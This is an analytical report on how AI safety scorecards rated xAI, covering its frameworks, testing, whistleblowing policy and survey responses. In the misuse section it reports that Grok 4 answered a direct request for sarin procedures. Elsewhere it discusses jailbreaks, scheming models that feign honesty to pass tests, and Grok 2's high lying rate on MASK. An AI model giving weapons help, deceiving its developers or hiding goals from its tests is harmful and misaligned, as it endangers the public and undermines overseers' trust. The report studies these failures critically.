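The objection is strongest for risk analysis, where the ceiling is only 39% because the methods barely exist. It is much weaker for security and governance, where AI companies can adopt practices from banks and other established industries. Most of xAI's shortfall is in those two areas and in its plans for handling dangerous capabilities. If xAI matched its best peers on risk treatment alone, its overall score would rise to about 28%, enough for third place.

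### Why the Index's reviewers call the thresholds non-binding

SaferAI supplies the indicators for the Safety Frameworks domain of the AI Safety Index, but the Index's reviewers decide the grades, so those grades are not fully independent of SaferAI's ratings. xAI got a D+ in this domain in both 2025 editions and a D in July 2026. The first D+ was ordinary, as two other companies got the same grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and none got higher than a C.

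Like SaferAI, the reviewers credit xAI with some useful threat modelling, but they call its thresholds "effectively non-binding". A threshold binds a company only if someone is responsible for noticing when a model crosses it and crossing it changes what the company may do next. xAI names no decision-maker and doesn't set out how crossing a threshold would lead to a decision about release.

OpenAI's framework includes such a step. Staff report test results to an internal safety group, which makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. A board committee can review the leaders' decision, and the full board can reverse it. The leaders can still act without the safety group, so the process doesn't guarantee caution, but outsiders know whom to hold responsible. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) warns that even the strongest companies lack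 independent oversight.

xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, which was well over the company's limit on lying, illustrates the effect of the missing step. The exception may have been sensible for a coding model, but the public does not know who approved it or whether anyone had the power to refuse.

The same vagueness could make xAI's framework hard to enforce in court. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator would struggle to prove a violation where xAI says only that it "may" do something.

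## What did AI Lab Watch measure, and where did xAI score points?

AI Lab Watch measured how well companies were preparing for AI that could cause an extreme catastrophe. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the site, scored xAI at 3% overall as of July 2025. About three quarters of that score came from one category, sharing information about risks, in which xAI scored 28% and ranked third of seven companies. It scored zero in four of the other six categories and at most 2% in the other two.

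### How the scorecard worked

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, described the site as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". He used public information to judge which actions on his list each company was taking. In May 2025, he replaced the original scorecard with one he had redone from scratch, as he announced in AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*. xAI's 3% comes from the new version.

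He grouped his criteria into seven categories and weighted each category by its importance for safety and by how much its criteria reveal about a company. That may be why misuse and security each count for 12% of the total, although he considers model theft a much bigger problem than misuse through the developer interface.

Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and admitted in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) that he didn't "feel great about the numbers". One commenter asked what a score of 37% or 50% meant and called it silly to give scores based on guesswork. One of the site's designers answered that the numbers help readers find the parts worth reading. The commenter had a point, since xAI's 3% doesn't mean that it had done 3% of the necessary work. The scores are one person's opinion, but they are more useful for comparing companies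 because that person applied the same list to all seven.

### How xAI got 3%

The table gives the scores that AI Lab Watch (2025) showed on 13 July 2025. The last column is xAI's score multiplied by the category's weight.

| Category | Weight | xAI | Best company | Points towards xAI's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 1% | 44% (Anthropic) | 0.27 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 2% | 8% (Google DeepMind) | 0.42 |
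| Boosting safety research | 14% | 0% | 68% (Anthropic) | 0 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 0% | 12% (Anthropic) | 0 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 0% | 5% (Google DeepMind) | 0 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 28% | 35% (Anthropic) | 2.24 |
| Planning | 6% | 0% | 26% (Google DeepMind) | 0 |
| Overall | 100% | 3% | 27% (Anthropic) | 2.93 |

Google DeepMind scored 21% overall, OpenAI 17% and Meta 5%. Microsoft tied with xAI at 3%, and DeepSeek came last with 1%. Without its points for sharing information, xAI would have scored less than 1%.

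xAI scored 28% in this category even though it had just released Grok 4 without a model card. The category rewarded companies for sharing information on incidents, risks and capabilities, but also for keeping private some capabilities research, the work that makes AI more powerful. Meta and DeepSeek, which published a lot of technical research and let anyone download their models, scored zero. Google DeepMind, which also published a lot of research, got 13%. xAI published far less, so its score may partly reflect what it kept private, though this is an inference from the pattern of scores. That possibility makes the 28% weak evidence that xAI was candid about risks.

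### Risk assessment

In May 2025 Stein-Perlman was also building a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, to examine the dangerous-capability evaluations that companies use to argue that their models are safe. He announced it in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), where he criticised every company he covered. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 24% on part of a research-engineering test when Anthropic ran it, but METR had already got 51% from an older Claude model. He concluded that Anthropic's testers had probably failed to bring out the newer model's full abilities.

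He wrote three sentences about xAI, saying that the company didn't test its models for dangerous capabilities, that it said it planned to at some point, and that it had missed its own deadline for an updated policy.

Outsiders could not verify the claim that xAI did no testing. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, said in July that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4, but Fortune noted that he gave no results. The Grok 4 card showed in August that xAI had tested the model. So xAI's 1% score in July is stronger evidence that it had published little than that it had tested little.

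Stein-Perlman remained critical once he could read the results. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, written about two weeks after the card came out, he called the biology and chemistry tests "low-effort" but said this hardly mattered, because xAI already accepted that Grok 4 had dangerous knowledge in those fields and was relying on safeguards. xAI ran no tests on nuclear or radiological weapons, arguing that the model probably couldn't help with them. Stein-Perlman thought that was likely true of Grok 4, but that the same argument would clear every future model too. xAI reported nothing on whether Grok could automate AI research.

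He also found that xAI had edited the card without saying so. The original version named the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, as an outside evaluator. According to that version, the institute had found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models, and that Grok 4 fell short of human professionals in a realistic hacking test. On 21 or 22 August, xAI deleted the institute's name and the paragraph on its findings. It kept the claim that third-party testing had put Grok 4's hacking below professional level, now without naming the tester. Stein-Perlman called this "somewhat suspicious" and said he didn't know what had happened.

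### Misuse prevention

xAI's August 2025 framework set a limit for misuse: a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. The Grok 4 card reported a rate of 0% or 1% on harmful queries, even when testers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. On AgentHarm, a separate test of harmful tasks that a model carries out in several steps, the rate was 14%.

About a week after xAI published the card, Stein-Perlman found that Grok 4 still complied with a direct request for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent. By the following week, it refused. xAI later published instructions against misuse that it had apparently added in late August to Grok's system prompt, the text a model receives before each conversation. That timing fits what Stein-Perlman saw, although he thought Grok was also filtering some words.

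A single request is weak evidence, and AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) acknowledged that xAI might have built its safeguards to be narrow but effective. Still, an answer to such a blunt request is hard to reconcile with a reported rate of 0% or 1%. Stein-Perlman suggested that xAI's test questions might have been unrealistic, for example because they openly stated an intention to do harm.

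He objected more fundamentally to using an average at all. A model could refuse 99 of 100 harmful requests and still be unsafe if one jailbreak works every time, because a determined user will find it and keep using it. He wanted xAI to have people try to break the safeguards, and to plan how it would spot and block new jailbreaks. xAI didn't mention any such testing in the card, and he found no such plan.

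### Security

xAI's claim that its security was good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models did not persuade him. Even Google didn't claim that much, he wrote in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. On the day xAI made the claim, news broke that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations. A week later Musk said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository.

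Neither incident involved an outsider stealing a model. The missing code is the more relevant incident. Hackers can bribe, threaten or impersonate an employee, so a company that can't stop its own engineers probably can't stop a capable criminal group either. Stein-Perlman suggested that xAI could settle the matter by letting an auditor inspect its security and comment publicly, or by publishing the results of a simulated break-in with sensitive details removed.

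His zero for xAI in July came before any of this. The category measures whether a company is preparing so that it can withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations by the time AI greatly speeds up research. That is a much harder test than keeping out criminals. AI Lab Watch pointed out that xAI wrote nothing about how it would improve its security.

### Scheming, research and planning

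Scheming means that an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while working to gain power. xAI's main safeguard against losing control of a model was its limit on lying in the MASK test. Stein-Perlman thought this safeguard was close to useless because a scheming model would behave honestly so that its developers would trust and release it. MASK's questions also have little to do with a model pursuing goals of its own. In one, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

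The limit was also looser than it looked, because answers that aren't lies include refusals and evasions. A model could lie in just under half of its answers, refuse or evade most of the other questions, and still pass. Grok 2, for example, lied in 63% of cases but was honest in only 14%.

He conceded that no existing benchmark gives much evidence that a model isn't scheming, but he criticized xAI for relying on one anyway. Google DeepMind, by contrast, planned to limit the damage a disloyal model could do, and Anthropic planned to audit its models for hidden goals. Neither plan earned many points. xAI scored 2%, the same as OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek, and Anthropic scored only 3%.

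When Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded xAI's own limit, Stein-Perlman objected that the framework made no exception for coding models. The Information reported the violation he found and quoted him as saying that xAI was "trying to do so quietly". xAI published the result in the model card but hid its conflict with the company's policy.

xAI was the only one of the seven companies to score zero in safety research; even DeepSeek got 8%. The category rewards companies for publishing work on extreme risks and for helping outside researchers. The AI Safety Index has also used the research tracking behind this category. Stein-Perlman attributed xAI's zero to its small safety staff, which he said was too small to do research or build complicated safeguards.

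xAI's zero for planning was less unusual, since OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek also got zero. AI Lab Watch found one respect in which xAI's later framework was stricter than those of the leaders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each left themselves room to relax their safeguards if competitors didn't adopt similar ones, and xAI had not. With so few firm promises in the framework, though, xAI had less to escape from.

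### What a low score says about xAI

A company that matched the best score in every category would have scored only 29% overall. Scheming, misuse and security make up 45% of the total weight, but the best scores in those three categories together contribute less than four points to that total.

Scores are this low because Stein-Perlman judged companies against what much more powerful systems would require. In his view, almost all the risk comes from future models, and today's practices matter mainly as a sign of whether a company is on track. He wrote that the risk from misaligned models is currently very small because they aren't capable enough to do great harm. So xAI's 3% doesn't mean that Grok was dangerous to use in July 2025.

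A company could also lose points without making a mistake, because some points were for steps that he didn't think it should take alone. He thought that level 3 on a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation, was right for the models of the time, and that real assurance would take level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable states. But he argued that even a careful company shouldn't adopt level 5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would put it under pressure to rush.

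Anthropic outscored xAI by about 24.5 points, and 21 of those came from risk assessment and safety research. Companies could already do useful work in both areas, and several had, so xAI's marks there show how far it trailed companies working under the same conditions. Its low marks for scheming and security mostly reflect problems that nobody had solved.

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, saying he might return or hand it to someone else. In his final scores, xAI had risen to 6% for risk assessment and 1% for misuse. The Grok 4 card may explain these increases, but Meta's risk-assessment score also rose from 1% to 6%, so he may have changed how he scored that category. If xAI's scores for information sharing and planning stayed the same, its overall score would have been about 4%.

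That score predates xAI's December 2025 framework, every model card from Grok 4.1 onwards, and the June 2026 rewrite of that framework, in which xAI (2026) lists jailbreaks among the risks it particularly focuses on.

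## How far can the scorecards' agreement about xAI be trusted?

The scorecards' agreement is strong evidence that xAI tells the public little about its safety work, but weaker evidence of how careful the company is in private. The graders read many of the same documents and borrow from each other, so their low marks are not all independent findings. Stanford University researchers, working largely independently, also rated xAI far below average, but they were measuring openness rather than safety.

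### What the scorecards share

The Future of Life Institute discloses what its AI Safety Index takes from other sources. In the Safety Frameworks domain, SaferAI provides the indicators and shares its evidence, while the institute's reviewers decide the grades. In Existential Safety, the institute builds on AI Lab Watch's tracking of companies' safety research and adds work published after the site's last update in September 2025. SaferAI has also relied on AI Lab Watch, for example when it wrote that xAI had removed specific capability thresholds from its framework.

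Safety Frameworks makes up a sixth of the overall score. The research tracking is used in one of the four Existential Safety indicators, which adds another 1/24 if reviewers weight the indicators equally. So roughly 21% of the Index score depends on material from the other two scorecards.

SaferAI's involvement can't explain xAI's F, because Safety Frameworks was one of the company's two best domains in July 2026. xAI's six domain scores add up to about 3.9, and its D in Safety Frameworks stands for at least 1.0 of that. Without that domain, its average would be at most:

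(3.9 − 1.0) ÷ 5 = 0.58

That is lower than its actual 0.65, and still an F.

A more serious problem in this domain is that the institute graded an old document. xAI issued a new framework on 30 December 2025, five months before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but the institute's grading sheet describes the version of 20 August 2025, the same one SaferAI scored at 16%. The D was therefore for the August text, not the December framework. The panel had probably given the August text a D+ in the winter edition. If so, the grade dropped because of a change in the grading rather than anything xAI wrote.

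The newer version, from December, might have scored slightly higher because xAI lists some of its security practices, including encryption of model weights and role-based access controls, and describes reviews of test results before release. But xAI kept the same two numerical limits and wrote that the expected benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks identified with a benchmark. The reviewers' main complaint, that crossing a threshold doesn't bind xAI to do anything, would still have applied.

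### Which low marks are separate findings?

The table sorts xAI's main weaknesses by who found them and what they relied on.

| Weakness | Who found it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vague safety framework | SaferAI, the Index panel, AI Lab Watch | xAI's August 2025 framework |
| Little published safety research | AI Lab Watch, the Index panel | Largely AI Lab Watch's tracking |
| Gaps in testing for dangerous capabilities | AI Lab Watch, the Index panel | Mostly xAI's own publications |
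| Harm from existing products | The Index panel | Outside benchmarks and reported incidents |
| Weak governance | SaferAI, the Index panel | Mostly what xAI has not published |

The three graders who criticised the framework all read the same text. Their agreement makes it less likely that one of them misread it, but adds no evidence about what xAI does day to day. The lack of safety research appears in two places, but is closer to one finding than two.

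The finding on current harms overlaps least with the others. Only the Index covers it, and much of the evidence doesn't come from xAI, so the company can't fix that grade by writing a better policy. Outsiders designed the benchmarks, and reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of others, including minors.

The graders partly disagree on governance. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for protecting whistleblowers, but the Index panel gave it an F in that domain, where three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing. SaferAI rewarded xAI for promising that employees could report concerns without retaliation. The institute also looks for a published policy explaining how the company handles reports, which only Anthropic and OpenAI have. Both judgments are reasonable, and xAI's F doesn't mean every grader found its protections worthless.

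### Stanford's check on xAI's openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, measures how much AI companies disclose. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs the project. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point, covering subjects from training data and water use to safety tests and customer numbers. For each indicator, the researchers state what would earn the point and explain their decision, so readers can check each score.

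xAI earned 14 points, against an average of about 41. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* has three long runs of zeros, which account for 53 of the 86 points it missed:

- All 20 indicators on training data. xAI did not say where it got its data, how much it used or how it treated the people who produced any of it.
- 13 in a row on risks, safeguards and release. For Grok 3, the model that most of the entries concern, xAI published no results from risk tests.
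- 20 in a row on how people use the model and what happens when something goes wrong, including incident reports and legal protection for outside researchers.

xAI earned points for publishing its system prompts, showing users Grok 3's reasoning and explaining how it enforces its usage rules. The Index panel also credits it for releasing some system prompts.

This check is more independent than the others. The Future of Life Institute lists Stanford's 2023 and 2024 editions as related work but doesn't say it used their scores. The two are still connected because CRFM also runs two of the safety benchmarks in the Index's Current Harms domain, but those benchmarks test how models behave, while the transparency score depends on what companies publish.

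The two projects also rank other companies differently. Anthropic leads the AI Safety Index, but Stanford's researchers put it in the middle of their field, along with Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The top three in Stanford's ranking all sell mainly to businesses. xAI's low marks on both are therefore more informative than they would be if the two projects always agreed.

xAI's 14 is probably a little too low for December 2025. The researchers relied largely on the February 2025 draft framework, in which xAI had not yet set thresholds and covered only future models. By the time they published, xAI had set two numerical limits and released test results for Grok 4. Updating the evidence might have earned points for listing risks, reporting test results, listing safeguards and setting thresholds, which would bring the score to 18.

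xAI might have earned another point at the end of December, when it described the sources of its training data to comply with a California law. The disclosure was still vague. xAI gave the size of its datasets as "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens", while Stanford asks for a figure precise to one significant digit. Even a total of 19 points would be less than half the average.

Stanford CRFM also made some careless or inconsistent decisions. Several entries cite a web address for the announcement of Grok 5, a model xAI had not released. Stanford CRFM gave xAI no credit for one passage of the draft framework as a list of safeguards, because the draft covered only future models, but gave xAI a point for the same passage under protections for its own products.

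Outsiders seem to have prepared xAI's entry, which reads like notes from a search of the company's website, with remarks such as "No information found on energy usage". *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. Some of xAI's shortfall may therefore be due to not taking part.

### Documents and silence

The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just doesn't describe them, which is the most basic problem with all these scores. For example, AI Lab Watch gave xAI a low mark for risk assessment in July 2025, but xAI turned out to have tested Grok 4. The institute also has no way to verify what companies claim.

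Documents can also make a company look better than it is. Stein-Perlman suspected this of the refusal rates in the Grok 4 card. A low score based on documents may be unfair to xAI, but direct inspection wouldn't necessarily raise it.

Treating a company's silence as evidence that it does nothing is unfair on some subjects. The institute doesn't try to grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it and sometimes have good reasons not to. Companies have less excuse for silence about whistleblowing, because they can publish their policies without helping a thief, and the institute's survey includes 16 questions on the subject. Five of the nine companies returned the survey in 2026, but xAI did not.

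Stanford's method is better than the Index's at distinguishing companies that lack a practice from companies that don't disclose whether they have it. A company can earn points by saying that it has no bug bounty for its models, no oversight body or no whistleblower policy. Around 20 of the points xAI missed were available for admissions of this kind. xAI has some safeguards and rules, so it couldn't truthfully have made every admission, but it could have earned each of these points by either describing what it did or saying that it did nothing. The zeros are fair as marks for openness, but they shouldn't count as proof that xAI lacked the practices.

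### Discretion, secrecy and mistakes

Index reviewers decide for themselves how much each piece of evidence matters. The institute admits that this discretion makes it harder to keep grades consistent across reviewers and domains. The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, which hides any disagreement between reviewers.

xAI also scores low under fixed scoring rules, such as SaferAI's and Stanford's. Its SaferAI score is only two points below the median, however, which makes it look less unusual. Graders' discretion can't explain xAI's low marks in general, but it could make the difference between a D and an F.

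Secrecy lets reviewers be blunt about powerful companies without fear of reprisal. The institute could still protect them if it published the spread of grades without names. That would have been especially useful for Governance, where reviewers disagreed about companies about which there was little evidence.

Besides giving OpenAI the wrong overall grade in its text, the July 2026 report contains other slips:

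- The text refers to "the eight companies" and then names nine.
- The survey has 35 questions according to the text, but the section headings in the table of contents add up to 34.
- The institute tells xAI to broaden its dangerous-capability tests in two separate recommendations that say almost the same thing.

None of these errors changes xAI's score, but they suggest hurried editing, which would help explain why the grading sheet uses an outdated version of xAI's safety framework. That error is much bigger than the others, because the framework is the company's main safety document.

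### Does the institute's campaigning affect the grades?

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter AI policy, and some of its views are built into the Index. One indicator in Information Sharing is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A company with excellent safety practices could fail both.

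If xAI earned nothing for these two indicators and the reviewers weighted all ten in the domain equally, leaving the two out would raise its Information Sharing score by a quarter and its overall score to about 0.70, the threshold for a D- instead of an F. The letter grade therefore depends partly on which indicators the institute chose to count. Even without these two, xAI's overall score would still be far below the 1.17 it received in December.

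The reviewers are independent of the institute, but some are campaigners. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which advocates AI regulation, and David Krueger started a well-known public statement on AI risk. Their views may well make them harsher on the whole industry, but it is harder to see why they would single out xAI, whose founder supported California's SB 1047, a fact reviewers still noted in 2026.

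### Mistral's objection

Mistral, the French company that came last in July 2026, said that the institute's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing AI, according to an AFP story on NDTV. AFP added that Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that he was "very disappointed" by the result and that Mistral had ignored repeated requests to answer the survey.

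Mistral has a point about at least one indicator, which covers whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A developer has little control over that once people have downloaded its model. The four companies that AFP identified as makers of open models all finished in the bottom five.

But openness doesn't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblower policy. It also didn't stop Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud from getting a C- in Current Harms, the domain that contains the indicator on safeguards. The objection does little to help xAI anyway. Stanford CRFM gave the company no point for open models because xAI did not release Grok 3's weights, which users would need to run the model themselves. xAI was also the only company in the bottom five that AFP did not describe as making open models.

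### Ties between the graders and xAI

The Center for AI Safety, where xAI's adviser Dan Hendrycks is a director, supplies benchmarks for the Index. He also co-authored the dashboard that publishes the results, according to the institute's bibliography. This is a conflict of interest, because an adviser who helps design a test could help the company prepare for it. The benchmarks measure honesty under pressure, among other things, and so does MASK, the test xAI uses for its limit on lying.

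The center's benchmarks are only one of nine indicators in Current Harms, or about 2% of the overall score with equal weights. xAI got an F in that domain, so any advantage it gained was too small to earn it a passing grade.

Musk also has a past connection to the institute, which he gave $10 million in 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but that assurance does not cover its former donors. A past donation would more likely make the institute lenient than harsh, but xAI has never scored above a D.

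## Has xAI answered, disputed or ignored the ratings?

xAI used to answer the AI Safety Index more reliably than most of its rivals, and then it stopped. It returned the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first three editions but not for the July 2026 edition, in which it got an F. When Reuters asked about the December 2025 grades, xAI sent back three words, apparently from an automated system. It is unclear whether the company has publicly disputed any grade, or whether it ever replied to SaferAI or AI Lab Watch.

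### Who returned the Index surveys

xAI submitted answers for the first three editions of the Future of Life Institute's report, one in 2024 and two in 2025, but not for the fourth, in July 2026. The Institute writes in the 2026 report that xAI "failed to submit for the first time since the first edition", which leaves unclear whether xAI answered in the first edition. It did, and the 2024 report prints its answers in full.

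The table combines what the four reports say about participation. Z.ai was called Zhipu AI until the second half of 2025.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Answered | Answered | Answered | No response |
| Z.ai | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| OpenAI | Declined | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Anthropic | Pointed to public documents | No response | Answered | Answered |
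| Google DeepMind | Pointed to public documents | No response | Answered | Answered |
| Meta | Pointed to public documents | No response | No response | Answered |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | No response | No response | No response |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | No response | No response |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | No response |

Until 2026, xAI and Z.ai were the only companies that had answered every one of the institute's surveys. The institute's press release for the winter edition obscured this by saying that five leading companies had participated "for the first time" (Cumming, 2025). No earlier survey had as many as five participants, but this was xAI's third.

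### What xAI disclosed in 2024

The Future of Life Institute's first survey had 85 questions, and many of xAI's answers read like quick notes from one person. When asked whether it had an internal body that reviewed decisions to release highly capable models, xAI replied "Not E's style", presumably meaning Elon Musk's. Asked about an internal audit team, it wrote, "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings to see what's happening." The report doesn't give Dan's surname, though Dan Hendrycks advises xAI.

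In other answers, xAI said it had no safety team yet but that interviews were starting. It promised to write up whistleblower protections "soon" and to set out how much risk it was willing to accept in an upcoming safety framework. It had no anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board or regulators.

xAI was just as blunt about security. It said that it had no full-time cybersecurity experts in February 2024, when Zhipu AI reported 50. It did not require staff to use multifactor authentication on all platforms, or more than one person to approve changes to the systems that ran its large models. xAI had only been founded the year before, which makes those answers less surprising, but it already had a chatbot on the market.

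On outside testing, xAI named Surge and Scale, which supply data and testing services to AI developers. It had not consulted top experts on any of the six risks in the survey, which included biological weapons, cyberattacks and political manipulation. It also said it did not test models during training for early signs of catastrophic capabilities, because its models were "not frontier".

Of xAI's answers in the survey, that last one comes closest to an objection, because the institute had selected xAI as a maker of state-of-the-art models. Grok 2 scored 1248 on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at the time, against 1300 for OpenAI's o1-preview and 1252 for Meta's largest Llama model. xAI could fairly say it was behind the leader, but Meta was barely ahead of xAI and had still tested whether its model could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

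The institute asked whether people could use xAI's systems to create deepfakes, meaning synthetic images or audio of a specific person, and the company said no. But by July 2026, reviewers were citing reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of others.

In another answer, xAI gave a threshold that it may since have crossed. The survey asked at what level of capability, if any, xAI would stop letting people download a model freely, restrict further training by customers, or check customers' identities. xAI gave the same answer to all three questions: "Expert-level virologist-level and cyberattack on critical infrastructure-level". Grok 4 later scored about three times as high as human experts on a test of practical virology.

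The wording leaves unclear whether either capability was enough on its own to require identity checks or a model needed both. If one was enough, xAI should arguably have been checking the identities of Grok 4's customers. If both were needed, Grok 4 was probably still under the limit, because outside testers had rated its hacking below professional level. This was also only a survey answer, and the two numerical limits in xAI's later framework did not include a commitment to identity checks at that level.

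### What xAI left blank

xAI skipped the hardest questions. It gave no definition of safety or alignment for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that can do most human intellectual tasks, and no plan for aligning AI that greatly exceeds human ability. It did not say how it would stop criminals or hostile states from misusing a very capable model that anyone could download. It also left blank a question on whether it would pause development if the risk of a global catastrophe became too high, and what probability of catastrophe it would accept.

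Zhipu AI left the same questions blank as xAI, and the other four companies didn't fill in the survey. xAI did tick building AGI as one of its goals. For its existential safety plan, which the panel would use to set a grade, xAI linked to an xAI blog post about Grok.

Answering frankly probably hurt xAI somewhat. It told the reviewers that it had no internal review board for major release decisions, and they criticised it for that. It got an F for governance. But it led the field in transparency and communication, and the one-step penalty for not engaging with the survey doesn't explain that lead. Giving Anthropic back a full step would have raised its score from 1.63 to about 1.93, still below xAI's 2.23.

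### What xAI disclosed in summer 2025

The second survey was shorter, with 34 mostly multiple-choice questions. The Future of Life Institute sent it on 28 May 2025 and gave companies until 17 June. By then xAI had a whistleblowing policy but had not made it public. It told the institute this was because the policy "only applies to xAI employees".

The policy had some strengths. It covered safety concerns that involved no specific rule violation, pressure to suppress such concerns, and misleading claims about what a model could do. Staff could report concerns in good faith without being certain that something was wrong, and they could go directly to a regulator. xAI also said that none of its employment or severance agreements contained clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety risks. OpenAI could not say the same because its confidentiality clauses limited some public disclosures.

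But the procedure for handling a report was weak:

- The human resources department ran it, and had to get management's approval before opening an investigation.
- Only current employees had protection from retaliation. Contractors and former employees did not.
- Staff could not report anonymously.
- xAI set no deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report. Neither did OpenAI.
- Whoever investigated had no guaranteed access to technical experts.

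The need for management approval is the most serious of these problems. An employee who thought managers were rushing out a dangerous model would have had to rely on managers to allow an investigation, or go to a regulator. OpenAI said its investigators could open a case involving senior executives and bring in outside experts without asking permission.

These details also put SaferAI's 75% for whistleblower protection in perspective, since a promise not to retaliate says little about who investigates a complaint.

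xAI said it had not commissioned any independent organisation to test Grok 3 for dangerous capabilities before release. This doesn't necessarily contradict its 2024 answer about Surge and Scale, because the 2025 question covered only organisations with no financial ties to the company. Because xAI answered no, it could skip the other five questions in that section, such as how much access testers had and whether they could publish their findings.

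xAI had no formal risk-management requirements for giving its own staff broad access to a new model. The institute asks about this because a model can cause harm before the public ever sees it, for example if it helps write the company's code. From a list of possible safeguards for internal use, xAI ticked only one, keeping records of everything staff typed and the model answered for at least 30 days. It did not tick the option of analysing those records for harmful use or for attempts by a model to act on its own.

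xAI counted four people in its technical safety teams. Three combined long-term research with practical work such as blocking jailbreaks, and one worked only on the safety of current products. OpenAI described several teams but gave no headcount, and Zhipu AI declined to answer, so xAI was the most open of the three on this question. It was also open about having no plan for keeping AGI under control, answering "No, but we're working on it". OpenAI said that it did have an internal plan. The panel gave both companies an F for existential safety.

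xAI was more reassuring about emergencies. It said that it could return Grok to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and that it had tested this within the past year. It did not claim to have a written emergency plan, a named person in charge or a recent full drill.

The institute can't check xAI's answers. Most were unflattering, however, which makes them more believable, because a company has little reason to invent a four-person safety team or a complaints process that needs management's approval. The favourable answers, such as the one on emergency tests, deserve more caution. In one answer, xAI described its safety framework as published, with "implementation in progress", but it had published only a draft that did not apply to any existing model.

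xAI returned the winter survey too, as the Future of Life Institute records, this time alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai.

### The survey that xAI did not return

The institute emailed the 2026 survey on 20 April and collected evidence until 3 June. xAI, which had responded to an earlier survey, did not respond to this one. Neither did Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. Meta responded for the first time.

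The report gives no reason for xAI's absence, so any explanation is a guess. The company was in upheaval that spring, between its merger into SpaceX and SpaceX's share listing in June. The survey may have got lost in the reorganisation, or lawyers may have been wary of new public statements just before the listing. xAI may also have decided that answering wasn't worth the trouble, since it had completed three surveys and never scored above a D.

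Failing to answer a survey doesn't show that a company has become less safe. Anthropic ignored the summer 2025 survey and still got the best overall grade, with an A- in both governance and information sharing. Skipping it did Anthropic little harm because the company had already published so much. xAI publishes less about its internal practices, so reviewers lose more information when it doesn't answer.

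In July 2026, the institute wrote that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. A year earlier, xAI had reported a safety team of four people. The reviewers may have considered that team too small to be meaningful, or its size may have changed since, which xAI could have clarified by answering one question.

xAI also missed a chance to tell the institute that its grading sheet described an outdated safety framework. The survey has a section on safety frameworks, and a reply mentioning the December version might have led the institute to update the sheet.

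The 2026 survey also had new wording that asked companies to explain any financial ties, governance ties or commercial dependence involving each outside organisation that tested their models. This information would have been useful in xAI's case, because its edited Grok 4 card no longer named the outside testers.

### What xAI told the press

xAI's best-documented reply to journalists came in December 2025. Reuters had asked the graded companies about the winter edition, in which xAI got a D. Kachwala (2025), in *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, reported that xAI said "Legacy media lies", in what seemed to be an automated response.

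xAI's reply to Reuters hardly counts as disputing the grade, because it names no error in the Index. If the reply was automated, nobody at xAI may have read the question. It was also aimed at Reuters, which only reported the grades, rather than at the academics and campaigners who gave them. The reply suggests that xAI had little interest in explaining itself to reporters.

xAI did engage with the graders. It returned the survey for that same edition, answering detailed questions about whistleblowing and testing, and knew that the institute publishes the answers. The three-word reply from its press office was apparently automated.

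Anthropic and Z.ai were also inconsistent: they returned the winter survey but did not respond to Reuters. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud responded to neither, and only OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded to both.

*It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), published by Fortune two days later, named xAI in its headline, alongside Meta and DeepSeek, as having earned some of the worst grades possible. It is less clear what xAI said, if anything, to journalists who covered the other editions or SaferAI's ratings, so its reply to Reuters may not be its standard response.

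### Have Musk, xAI staff or advisers disputed a grade?

xAI could have objected on specific points, such as the outdated framework in the 2026 Index or AI Lab Watch's claim that it did not test for dangerous capabilities. Whether Musk or anyone on xAI's staff has publicly raised these points, or asked a grader for a correction, is unclear. A company can also complain privately, and graders don't have to publish the correspondence.

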